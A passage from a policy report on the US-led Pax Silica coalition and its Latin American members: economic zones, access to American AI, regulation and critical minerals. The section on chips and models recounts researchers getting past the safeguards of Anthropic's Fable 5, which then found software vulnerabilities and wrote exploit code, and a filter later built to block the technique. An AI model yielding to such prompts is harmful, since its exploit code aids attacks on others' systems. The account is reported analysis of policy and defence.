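An economic security zone is an area in a partner country where the two governments encourage industries they consider important to their supply chains. Helberg hoped that the one planned in Kazakhstan would be the first of "a handful of such zones" and that they would eventually work as a network.

The State Department has a similar but larger plan for the Philippines, an industrial hub for electronics and semiconductors. Jamison gives its area as 4,000 acres, or about 16 square kilometres. Bean gives 40,000 acres, which is probably a slip, since it is exactly ten times as much. The hub would offer companies lower labour costs, with chip packaging, mineral processing and automated factories close together. But Bean warns that other governments won't consider the model workable until the partnerships with American and multinational companies are completed.

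Any of the five countries could ask for a zone. Chile might propose one for processing copper and lithium, and Panama one beside its ports. Several Latin American countries already have free-trade zones, so a new zone would need something extra to differ from them, such as a guaranteed buyer or American financing.

### Access to American chips and models

The pledge of access to the "full stack" departed from the AI Diffusion Framework, which had put the five Latin American countries in the middle tier along with India. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the pledge a "volte-face" and notes that Washington had not yet attached licensing requirements to it. But the pledge does not remove any requirements either. The Commerce Department decides on export licences, and the Declaration, a State Department project, does not limit that authority.

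A country does not have to join Pax Silica to buy advanced chips, since the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors even to China. Membership also does not guarantee access to the best AI models, as members learned in June 2026.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government issued Anthropic an export-control order. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check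 users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities.

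The order made no exception for Pax Silica members, so citizens of Britain and Japan, which had been in the coalition since its first day, lost access too. The ban also covered cyber defenders from international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It was still in force when Helberg opened the June summit and welcomed the new signatories.

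The National asked the State Department how the two policies fitted together. A representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" and that the coalition was based on that understanding. Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but he said at the summit that Washington was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that nobody used them to attack friends and partners.

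On 26 June, the day the Latin American governments signed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order. His letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Declaration also offers access to "trusted partners", but Lutnick meant approved organisations, not countries. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that about 100 of them regained access. Anthropic described those whose access it had restored by 30 June as "a set of US organizations".

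The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also proposed giving officials earlier access to test powerful new models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to more American and foreign organisations. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

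The order was brief and responded to a particular security concern, so it should not be read as a decision to keep advanced AI from allies permanently. But it was not entirely isolated. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had approved. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American AI. Such a system would bring back the Diffusion Framework's tiers in another form, and it is unclear whether signing Pax Silica would put a country in a better tier.

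Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary now at the Brookings Institution, thinks the order damaged the administration's export plans. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, which led foreign customers to look for alternatives to US technology. He says some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to give them more control over the technology they use. He wants Washington to follow through on Pax Silica and consult partners before it acts.

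The signatories' stated aim of reducing excessive dependencies supports some caution about American suppliers. A hospital or tax office that runs on one foreign company's model is seriously dependent on that company if it may have to switch the model off at a few hours' notice. The sensible course for the five Latin American governments is to buy American AI if it is the best available, but keep a second supplier.

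### Too loose, or usefully flexible?

Critics of the coalition have focused on its loose structure and US dominance. In an early assessment, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, liked the idea of coordinating allies' work on AI but found the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. It also doubted that an "America First" government would build an alliance that benefited everyone. Bean summarises the later criticism that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its choice of members.

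Bean nevertheless considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind to support American technological leadership. He argues that since no country can supply everything AI needs, a flexible structure lets Washington work with each partner on what that partner does best. Chile can contribute minerals without first agreeing on chip policy with the Netherlands, and Panama can work on shipping without having a semiconductor industry. A binding treaty among more than twenty governments would take years to negotiate and probably contain only what the most reluctant could accept.

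This is a good argument for a loose common text, but the advantage is mostly for the United States, which can choose which strengths to use and when. A partner has no agreed way to ask for something in return. Bean himself warns that the coalition's efforts "will be undercut if clear benefits are not available to partners", and in his earlier article he called for American spending and commitments "rather than just one-way supplication".

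Bean also noted in that article that investments in chip factories, mines or undersea cables often take five to ten years, while the Trump administration had three years left. Companies therefore need some assurance that the policy will survive a change of president and that tariffs will not suddenly remove the profit from a project, and Pax Silica offers neither. A binding purchase contract or money that Congress has already approved would reassure them more than a longer declaration.

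Bean proposed that, to gain credibility, the coalition should have some firm investments, contracts to buy minerals, construction work on specific projects, or funding in the US budget by its first anniversary in December 2026. Its main collective step in the autumn, the San Francisco Declaration, was another document, and none of the five Latin American members signed it. The offers that could bring them money or technology still depended on decisions by the US government and private companies.

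## The joint statement on AI regulation and the five countries' own rules

The Declaration barely covers regulation. The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which 35 governments signed around the June summit, favours AI rules that encourage investment and new products. Like the Declaration, it creates no legal duties, so a government can sign it and still regulate AI. This matters most for Chile, where Congress has been considering an AI law with fines for companies that break its rules on high-risk systems.

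### What the signatories agreed

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is little more than a page long. Like the Declaration, it begins with the physical side of AI: critical minerals, energy, computing and chips. It then sets out three priorities.

The signatories support policies that advance innovation and attract investment, and aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They want it to help "builders" (a Silicon Valley word for people who create products and companies), startups, workers, citizens, communities and the platforms these groups use, so that all of them can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. The signatories don't define "pro-growth" or "trusted", or name any kind of rule that a government should avoid or repeal.

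The second priority is cooperation on energy, minerals, skilled labour and semiconductors, including joint research. The signatories will also explore exporting "our AI stack" together to partner countries. The five Latin American countries can supply some of the inputs, but they are more likely to buy the finished technology than to export it.

The third concerns private companies. The governments want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders, encourage investment in data centres and widen access to computing power. They support both open models, which developers publish for others to run and modify, and closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. A Costa Rican startup could benefit from either kind, but the signatories do not promise it any money or computing time.

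The Joint Statement omits several of the Declaration's main concerns, including dumping, overcapacity and the screening of foreign investment. It also omits the usual reasons for regulating AI, with no reference to privacy, discrimination, human rights or harm to users. Its nearest equivalents are the phrase "secure and trusted" and a closing mention of the rule of law. The Declaration does call trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", according to the copy published by the Government of Lithuania.

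The signatories of the joint statement never rank growth and regulation against each other, although MLex summarised the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. MLex's summary is closer to Helberg's own view. He told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported, and wrote on X that the future of AI would depend on who builds first, not on who regulates first, according to Benzinga. His remarks are a good guide to how Washington will interpret the statement, but the other governments did not endorse them by signing it.

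The statement also resembles US domestic policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, however, the administration used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's new models, so it does accept restrictions when it sees a security threat.

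### Did all five sign it?

All five countries probably signed the joint statement, but the published totals don't prove it. The State Department released the official list of signatories on 26 June. Japan's Foreign Ministry says that 35 governments signed and that 35 countries and regions attended the summit. If these were the same 35, the list includes all five countries, because they joined Pax Silica at the summit.

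The figures from Tanner and colleagues leave some doubt. They count 24 Pax Silica signatories after the summit and more than 12 "affiliate" countries that took part. That is at least 37 in total, so at least two did not sign the statement.

Bahrain signed the statement without joining the coalition. The official Bahraini notice *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (nasser.bh, 2026) presents it as an agreement between Bahrain and the United States, signed by Bahrain's ambassador and Helberg. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* correctly reports that Bahrain was not yet a member but mistakenly says Pax Silica has 35 members.

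### The rules in the five countries

At the start of 2026, El Salvador was the only one of the five countries with a general law on AI, which was meant to promote the technology. Chile had come closest to adopting broad restrictions. Argentina, Costa Rica and Panama relied mainly on data protection laws, strategies and guidance.

| Country | Main rules and policies already adopted | Proposals at the start of 2026 |
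|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Data protection law of 2000; voluntary AI guidance of 2023 | Several AI bills in Congress |
| Chile | National AI policy; data protection law of 2024, due to take effect on 1 December 2026 | Risk-based AI bill in the Senate |
| Costa Rica | Data protection law of 2011; AI strategy for 2024–2027 | Several AI bills in the Legislative Assembly |
| El Salvador | AI promotion law of 2025; data protection law of 2024 | No major restrictive bill |
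| Panama | Data protection law of 2019 | AI bills and work on a national strategy |

Signing the Joint Statement did not change any of these rules, though legislators may have changed some of them since June for other reasons. The only change already scheduled was the start of Chile's new data protection law, whose date Congress set in 2024, before Pax Silica existed.

**Chile.** President Gabriel Boric's government sent its AI bill to Congress in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Kast's government, which took over in March 2026, has considerable influence over the bill because it can propose amendments and decide whether to ask Congress to treat the bill as urgent. Slow progress in the Senate would therefore not show that the Joint Statement had caused the delay.

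Chile's data protection law applies to any AI system that uses personal information. It creates an agency that can fine companies, and it gives people rights against fully automated decisions about them. A bank that refuses loans by algorithm will therefore have legal duties to its customers even if the AI bill fails.

**El Salvador.** In February 2025, the Legislative Assembly passed the Law for the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence and Technologies, which created a national AI agency to encourage research, development and use. Of the five countries' policies, this one fits the Joint Statement most easily, but it was not a result of the statement, which came 16 months later.

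El Salvador courts AI companies at home, but it has also taken a leading part in international talks on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that Egriselda López, its permanent representative to the United Nations, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. All 193 UN member states had a seat, and the agenda included safety and human oversight as well as AI's benefits.

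**Argentina.** President Milei's government has tried to attract AI companies by promising light regulation. In 2024 Demian Reidel, then Milei's chief economic adviser, promoted the country to technology investors as an alternative to places with stricter rules. Argentina has no general AI law. Officials issued guidance on trustworthy AI in 2023, before Milei took office, but it is voluntary. Members of Congress have introduced bills with stronger duties, some similar to European law, but Milei's government has shown little interest in that approach.

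Argentina's government regulates companies' use of AI lightly, and it also uses AI itself. In July 2024 the Security Ministry created a unit to apply AI to policing, including analysing past crimes to predict future ones. Mariela Belski, the director of Amnesty International in Argentina, warned that large-scale surveillance would lead people to censor themselves. Data protection law and constitutional rights still apply, but Argentina has no AI law that sets specific conditions for the unit's tools.

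Costa Rica's science and technology ministry published a national AI strategy in 2024. It combines training, research and investment with ethical principles, but it cannot impose fines on companies. Legislators have proposed several AI laws, including one they had ChatGPT draft in 2023. Other proposals cover responsible promotion and the use of AI systems. Costa Rica can therefore still choose between a law that mainly supports the industry and one that mainly restricts it.

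Panama's data protection law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. Deputies in the National Assembly have proposed AI laws, and the national science secretariat has worked on a strategy. The American-funded system for checking cargo could become one of the Panamanian authorities' most important uses of AI, but the Joint Statement contains no standards for how customs officers should use computer-generated risk assessments.

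### How Chile's bill would treat a high-risk system

The bill that Boric's government introduced follows the EU's AI Act in regulating uses of AI according to the harm they could do. A few uses, such as manipulating people without their knowledge, would be illegal. High-risk systems would be legal under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, would mostly need to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and few new requirements would apply to the rest.

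A system counts as high-risk if it could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, among other interests. The bill leaves the detailed list of high-risk uses to later regulations. Suppose that the list includes recruitment, as the EU's does, and that a company in Santiago sells software that ranks job applicants.

The company would first have to classify its own product, but would not need a permit to sell it. It would then have to look for and reduce foreseeable harms, for example by testing whether the software gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. It would need suitable data, technical documentation and automatic records of how the system operates. It would have to give employers enough information to understand the rankings, and a person would have to be able to supervise and overrule the system. The software would also need to be accurate and secure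 against attack.

These duties would continue after the sale. If the company ignored them, the data protection agency could fine it up to 10,000 monthly tax units (roughly $750,000) under the 2024 text. The Senate could still change the duties and the fines.

Chile could pass this provision and still honour the Joint Statement. The signatories want companies to be able to test, deploy and expand AI, and the software company could do all three. The bill avoids one of the most common causes of delay by not requiring official approval in advance. It also provides for supervised test environments, where companies can try new systems with the regulator's help. Records and security tests serve the statement's aim of "secure and trusted" AI.

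The difficulty is that a Chilean startup with a dozen employees cannot spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over many countries, as a large American supplier can. If the paperwork drove small companies out of the market, critics could reasonably say that Chile had signed up to a pro-growth approach and then done the opposite. But that criticism would be about the law's results, and the Joint Statement has no procedure for settling it.

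Estonia shows that a country can sign the Joint Statement and still regulate AI strictly. It signed a text on AI at the June summit, almost certainly the Joint Statement, and as an EU member it must apply the AI Act, which is at least as demanding as Chile's bill. The EU itself signed the Pax Silica Declaration that week and kept the act. It has, however, postponed the act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chile's senators could use the delay to see which European rules work before copying them.

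### Regional promises on AI governance

Latin American governments have also made promises to one another about AI that put more weight on protection. On 25 and 26 June, the same days as the Washington summit, ministers and senior officials met in Santo Domingo to discuss the ethics of AI. They approved a plan for 2026–2027 that covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). Its projects include a regional group of specialists on disinformation and a common standard for data infrastructure. Twenty countries agreed to the plan, SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

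Chile has been part of the series of meetings since it began in Santiago in 2023. MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), from the Colombian technology ministry, lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama, but not El Salvador, as participants in a related summit in Colombia in August 2024. Argentina attended eight months after Milei took office, so even his government has been willing to discuss common principles.

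A third text followed in December 2026, when 24 countries meeting in São Paulo approved a regional digital agenda for the period to 2028, with Brazil as chair and support from the UN's economic commission for the region. The aim is for Latin America to produce its own technology and not only consume it, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). Paraguay's president hopes for much the same from Pax Silica.

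These regional plans are about as easy to ignore as the Joint Statement. A government in both groups can cite one to investors and the other to digital rights organisations, but its domestic law will show which it takes more seriously.

### The argument over lighter regulation

Helberg defends the statement by arguing that innovation, entrepreneurship and investment are the surest way to widely shared prosperity. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected global governance of AI at the AI summit in New Delhi in February and presented this as the way to "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On this view, a country gains control over AI by acquiring and using it, and international rules would hinder this.

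Many governments share at least part of this outlook. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on its priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. A finance minister in San José or Panama City may see a lack of AI as a more immediate problem than too much of it.

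Small countries also have a practical reason to avoid unusual rules. A foreign company may not think it worth adapting its product for a market of five million people, and local users would then get it late or not at all. The EU's postponement supports the worry about acting too early, since even a regulator with far more staff than Panama's needed extra time. But light rules alone do not bring investment. A company building a data centre also needs cheap electricity, good network connections and confidence that the next government won't reverse the policy.

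The opposing argument is that waiting is also risky. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair, warned in July that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, warned the Geneva meeting against a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for companies by weakening protections.

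In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful AI models and assessment by outside experts. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. All six are in Pax Silica. The United States, Japan, India and Britain, which are also members, did not sign. The coalition therefore has no common position on mandatory testing, and a Latin American government that favoured it would be in agreement with some other members.

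Critics also object to outside influence on domestic law. Bean, who supports Pax Silica, observes that the US government seems keen to keep partners out of what he calls the "digital sovereignty trap". A Chilean legislator could reasonably ask why a text written in Washington should affect a Chilean law on hiring, although Chile's bill already draws heavily on EU rules and would reflect foreign influence even without American advice.

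The United States exerts pressure more directly through trade talks than through the Joint Statement. In November 2025 Argentina and the United States announced the outline of a trade deal in which Argentina would accept American data protection as adequate for transfers of personal information and would not discriminate against American digital services. A country that breaks such a promise could face higher tariffs, whereas the Joint Statement has no penalties.

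The case for waiting is strongest for testing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. None of the five countries is home to a leading developer, and their regulators would struggle to test such models alone. Sharing the work with others would make more sense, and the September statement includes a call to give countries in every region access to trusted evaluations. The case for waiting is weaker for AI used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Protection in these areas has to come from national law, because no regulator in Washington or Brussels will step in when software wrongly rejects a job applicant in Santiago or flags an innocent person to the police in Buenos Aires.

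## Which minerals AI hardware needs and where they are refined

AI hardware contains thousands of tonnes of copper and much smaller amounts of several rarer materials. Among the bulk materials, Chile is strong in copper, and both Chile and Argentina are strong in lithium. China is strongest in the rarer materials and also refines much of the copper and lithium that other countries mine.

### What goes into chips, servers and data centres

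Manufacturers make most chips from silicon, which is abundant, and wire the circuits with copper. For some parts they use gallium compounds instead, such as gallium nitride in the converters that step electricity down to the low voltages processors need, and gallium arsenide in the lasers that send data along optical fibres. The fibres contain germanium. Fibre optics was the largest US use of germanium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. The magnets in hard drives and cooling fans contain rare earths.

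Copper carries most of the electricity in a data centre. Aluminium cables can do the same job, but they have to be thicker, and server halls are short of space. Designers use aluminium mainly for cooling systems and racks.

Lithium-ion batteries keep servers running until backup generators start, and larger ones store electricity for the grid. At roughly 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour, batteries that could run a one-gigawatt data centre for four hours would contain about 400 tonnes. That is 0.7% of Chile's 2025 output as reported in *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026). Batteries account for 88% of lithium use, but electric cars are a much bigger market than data centres.

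### The copper in a one-gigawatt data centre

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a centre for training AI models contains 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, or 47 tonnes in China, where operators install more backup equipment. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so a large site outside China would need:

1,000 megawatts × 39 tonnes per megawatt = 39,000 tonnes

Chile mined about 5.3 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to the USGS reference chapter *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The data centre would use 0.7% of a year's output, or less than three days' mining. It needs most of that copper only once, during construction.

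The estimate of copper tonnage per megawatt is the weakest part of the calculation. Google and mining companies, including BHP and Rio Tinto, supported the S&P Global study, and miners benefit from high demand forecasts. Other estimates vary widely. *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch*, from Tom's Hardware, gives figures for a Microsoft site in Chicago and figures from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. S&P Global (2024) reported a much lower figure from analysts at the bank Macquarie.

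| Estimate | Tonnes per megawatt | Copper in 1 gigawatt (tonnes) | Share of Chile's 2025 mine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie, modern data centre | 4.2 | 4,200 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft's Chicago site, built in 2009 | 27 | 27,000 | 0.5% |
| S&P Global, AI training outside China | 39 | 39,000 | 0.7% |
| S&P Global, AI training in China | 47 | 47,000 | 0.9% |
| Schneider Electric, including later refits | 66 | 66,000 | 1.2% |

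Even the highest estimate is less than Chile's copper output in five days. S&P Global expects the industry as a whole to add up to 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year until 2030. At 39 tonnes per megawatt, that would take up to 1.17 million tonnes of copper a year, equal to 22% of Chile's output and 5% of the world's.

These figures leave out the power lines and substations that supply a site. The research company Wood Mackenzie found that grid upgrades create three to four times more demand for copper and aluminium than server-only estimates include, according to Press Portal's *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium* (2026). Four times the 39,000 tonnes would be 156,000 tonnes, about 3% of Chile's annual output.

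Engineers are also finding ways to use less copper. S&P Global estimates that replacing the copper data cables between racks with optical fibre could save 4 or 5 tonnes per megawatt. Nvidia also wants to raise the voltage inside data centres to 800 volts, so that a wire of the same thickness can carry 157% more power, according to Andy Home's Reuters column *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*. Switching to fibre reduces the need for copper, which Chile supplies, but increases the need for germanium, whose export China controls.

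### Who mines and who refines

Each mineral is refined differently. A copper smelter turns concentrate into slabs that are about 99.8% pure, and a refinery then raises the purity above 99.99%. A lithium refinery turns brine or crushed rock into chemicals for battery makers. Rare earths occur together and are chemically very similar, so separating them takes many steps.

The mining shares below come from USGS tonnages for 2025, including the rare earth tonnages in Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). The copper refining shares also come from USGS. The lithium and rare earth refining shares are International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) by BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

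| Mineral | Largest shares of mining | Largest known shares of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile 23%, DR Congo 14%, Peru 12%, China 8% | China 48%, DR Congo 10%, Chile 6%, Japan 5% |
| Lithium | Australia 32%, China 21%, Chile 19%, Zimbabwe 10%, Argentina 8% | China 74% |
| Rare earths | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7%, Myanmar 6% | China 84% (magnet elements only) |

The lithium mining shares exclude the United States, which does not publish its output. The IEA puts China's share of rare-earth mining lower, at 59%, probably because it counts a different set of elements.

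Copper has the widest gap between mining and refining. China refined almost eight times as much as it mined, using imported material and scrap as well as its own ore. Chile refined only about a third as much as it mined, so it exported most of its copper for processing.

Argentina and Chile are better placed in lithium. Latin America refines only about a fifth of its main energy minerals, according to the IEA, but lithium is an exception because producers there have built chemical plants alongside extraction. World refining is still very concentrated, with three countries doing 85% of it in 2024, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable-development think tank.

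### Why a new mine may not reduce dependence on China

In 2022 the United States was one of the largest miners of rare earths but still depended on imports for more than 95% of the refined products it needed. It mined 42,500 tonnes but produced only 95 tonnes of the compounds and metals that manufacturers use, and it exported most of the rest.

By 2025 American plants were producing 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals, and dependence on imports had fallen to 67%. New refining in the United States and Malaysia also helped reduce China's share of magnet rare-earth refining from more than 90% to 84%. These gains came mainly from processing plants.

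The same problem can recur further along the supply chain. According to the IEA, existing and planned rare-earth refineries outside the dominant country could handle about two-thirds of the ore that mines outside it are expected to produce by 2035, but planned magnet factories could use only a third. Planned production of cathodes, the battery parts that contain lithium, is also only about a third of expected lithium mining capacity. Argentina and Chile could therefore refine all their lithium at home and still send much of it to Chinese battery factories.

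Copper smelting is a particularly hard business to enter. Mines normally pay a smelter a fee to process their concentrate, but China has built so much capacity that the benchmark fee for 2026 fell to zero. China now has half of the world's smelting capacity, up from about 15% in 2005. Smelters elsewhere ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025. Across critical minerals, the IEA finds that building a refinery outside the dominant country costs from 20% to over 150% more, and running one costs about 50% more.

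A mine can still be a useful first step, because a new refinery needs a reliable supply of ore. But the refinery will probably also need government help, such as cheap loans or a guaranteed price. This supports the Atlantic Council's call for a fund to build refineries in producing countries, though the Pax Fund is too small to pay for many.

### China's export controls

China has expanded its export controls since 2023, when it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports of both, and of antimony, to the United States. In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Some carmakers then had to slow or stop production.

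In October 2025 China expanded its controls to five more rare earths and claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese material. It suspended these rules after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

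China's ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that sales to American military users remain illegal. The April 2025 licences remain in force, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

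| Material | Chinese control | Production in Argentina and Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium, antimony | Licences; ban on sales to the US on hold until 27 January 2027 | Neither is a major producer |
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Licences since April 2025 | Neither is on the USGS list of producers |
| Five more rare earths, including erbium | Licences on hold until 10 January 2027 | Neither is on the USGS list of producers |
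| Graphite | Licences since 2023; some newer rules on hold | Neither is a major producer |
| Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium | Licences since 2025 | Neither is a major producer |
| Molybdenum, silver | Licences since 2025 and 2026 | Chile mines both; Argentina mines silver |

Copper is not on the list. China restricts some lithium battery products and technology, but not the lithium compounds that Argentina and Chile sell.

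Shortages of a mineral can cause large problems even when its market is small. The United States imported about 24 tonnes of germanium in 2025, worth about $66 million. At that year's average copper price, the copper in a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about six times as much. The ban cut American imports of germanium metal by 67% that year, and the metal's average price in Europe roughly doubled to $4,100 per kilogram. Gallium, dysprosium and terbium now cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

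### Do Argentina and Chile relieve the tightest shortages?

The best argument for the importance of Chile and Argentina is the volume of copper and lithium they supply. The IEA expects copper supply to fall 25% short of demand in 2035, even with planned mines, and it also expects a lithium deficit. Chile mines more copper than any other country, and data centres need copper for wiring and grid connections. The United States also depends directly on both countries. Chile provided 68% of its refined copper imports in 2021–2024, and Chile and Argentina together provided 97% of its lithium imports.

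Chile's copper could also yield some of the rarer materials. Smelters recover tellurium and other minor metals as by-products, so a country that exports copper concentrate loses the chance to do so. The IEA wants governments to treat copper and zinc smelters as strategic for this reason. But smelting more copper in Chile would add little to the gallium supply, because gallium comes mainly from aluminium ore.

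A counterargument is that the most serious shortages are in other materials. When the IEA assessed concentration, possible substitutes and economic importance together, it found some of the greatest risks in gallium, germanium, magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten, tellurium and cobalt. Home likewise thinks gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to delay data centres. South America also produces molybdenum, which is subject to Chinese controls, but this does not help much because the United States is already a net exporter of it.

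A copper shortage would also affect the AI industry differently from a gallium shortage. Data centres and their power supply used about 1.1 million of the world's 28 million tonnes of copper in 2025, or 4%. Technology companies can outbid most other buyers, so a copper shortage would probably raise their costs and leave less for builders and appliance makers. With a material like gallium, a higher offer may not help if one country controls nearly all of the supply and refuses an export licence.

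Joining Pax Silica has not added any copper or lithium to the market, and the two countries were already selling both to the United States. Chile's copper output fell by 5.8% in the first quarter of 2026, before the country joined (Richani, 2026, *Chile's Copper Mine Output Decreased 5.8% in Q1*).

The claim therefore holds for the materials the industry needs in bulk, but not for those in tightest supply. According to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), trade figures list Chile as the source of 4% of American imports of ytterbium, a rare earth, but the material came from elsewhere. Brazil, which is not a member of the coalition, is the better prospect for rare earths in Latin America. A mine there already produces concentrate rich in dysprosium and terbium, and in November 2025 the US government's development bank approved a $465 million loan to expand it.

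## Argentina's lithium, copper, uranium and energy

Argentina already exports lithium, oil and gas, but it has no large copper mine operating and produces no uranium. Most of what it offers Pax Silica would come from mines that companies hope to open over the next ten years.

Foreign Minister Pablo Quirno announced on 24 June 2026 that Argentina would join Pax Silica. He wrote on X that the country would take part in efforts "to secure investment, build infrastructure and create incentives" throughout the AI supply chain (Pollio, 2026, *Argentina joins the Pax Silica alliance*). He also wanted Argentina to establish itself as a reliable supplier of critical minerals and a significant player in technology.

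### What Argentina produces today

The government's figures support the claim for lithium, but not yet for copper or uranium. The table uses data from the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Minerales críticos* (2026), published a month before Argentina joined Pax Silica.

| Mineral | Current production | Known deposits | Exports in 2025 | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 7.9% of world output in 2025 (fifth place) | 12% of world reserves | $915 million | 7 operating, 14 advanced, 45 at earlier stages |
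| Copper | One small mine in Jujuy | 17.1 million tonnes of reserves | None on a large scale | 8 advanced, 67 at early stages |
| Uranium | None since the late 20th century | 34,250 tonnes of recoverable resources | None | 4 advanced, 17 at earlier stages |

Argentina has more than 115 million tonnes of copper resources, but only about 15% of that counts as reserves, the part that a company could mine profitably at today's prices and with today's technology.

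Mining exports reached a record $6.1 billion in 2025. Gold made up two-thirds of this and lithium only 15%, so the minerals relevant to Pax Silica are still a small part of the industry.

The ministry expects lithium exports to exceed $11 billion by 2035, twelve times the 2025 figure. The advanced copper projects could produce about 5,000 tonnes in 2028 and 1.5 million tonnes in 2035, more than a quarter of what Chile mines now. The copper forecast assumes that companies finance and build several huge mines in the Andes at about the same time, so some delay is likely.

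Uranium production is further off. Argentina has the technology to convert and enrich uranium and runs three nuclear power reactors, but it imports the uranium for them. Chubut, one of the provinces with the main uranium deposits, has banned open-pit metal mining since 2003. The country's only industrial output of rare earths was about a tonne of monazite, a mineral that contains them, in the 1950s.

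### From brine to lithium carbonate

Argentina's lithium lies under salt flats in the high, dry north-west, dissolved in brine much saltier than seawater. Wells pump the brine into shallow ponds, where sun and wind evaporate the water over a year or more. Ordinary salt crystallises first, followed by other unwanted salts, and operators add lime to remove magnesium. A plant then purifies the concentrated brine and adds sodium carbonate, which makes lithium carbonate form as a white solid. Workers filter, wash, dry and pack it for export.

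Argentina's main lithium product is lithium carbonate, a processed chemical worth much more than brine. It is only about 19% lithium by weight, and some of it needs further purification before battery makers can use it.

The process uses a lot of brine. If each litre contains 0.6 grams of lithium and the plant recovers half of it, one tonne of lithium carbonate, which contains 188,000 grams of lithium, requires:

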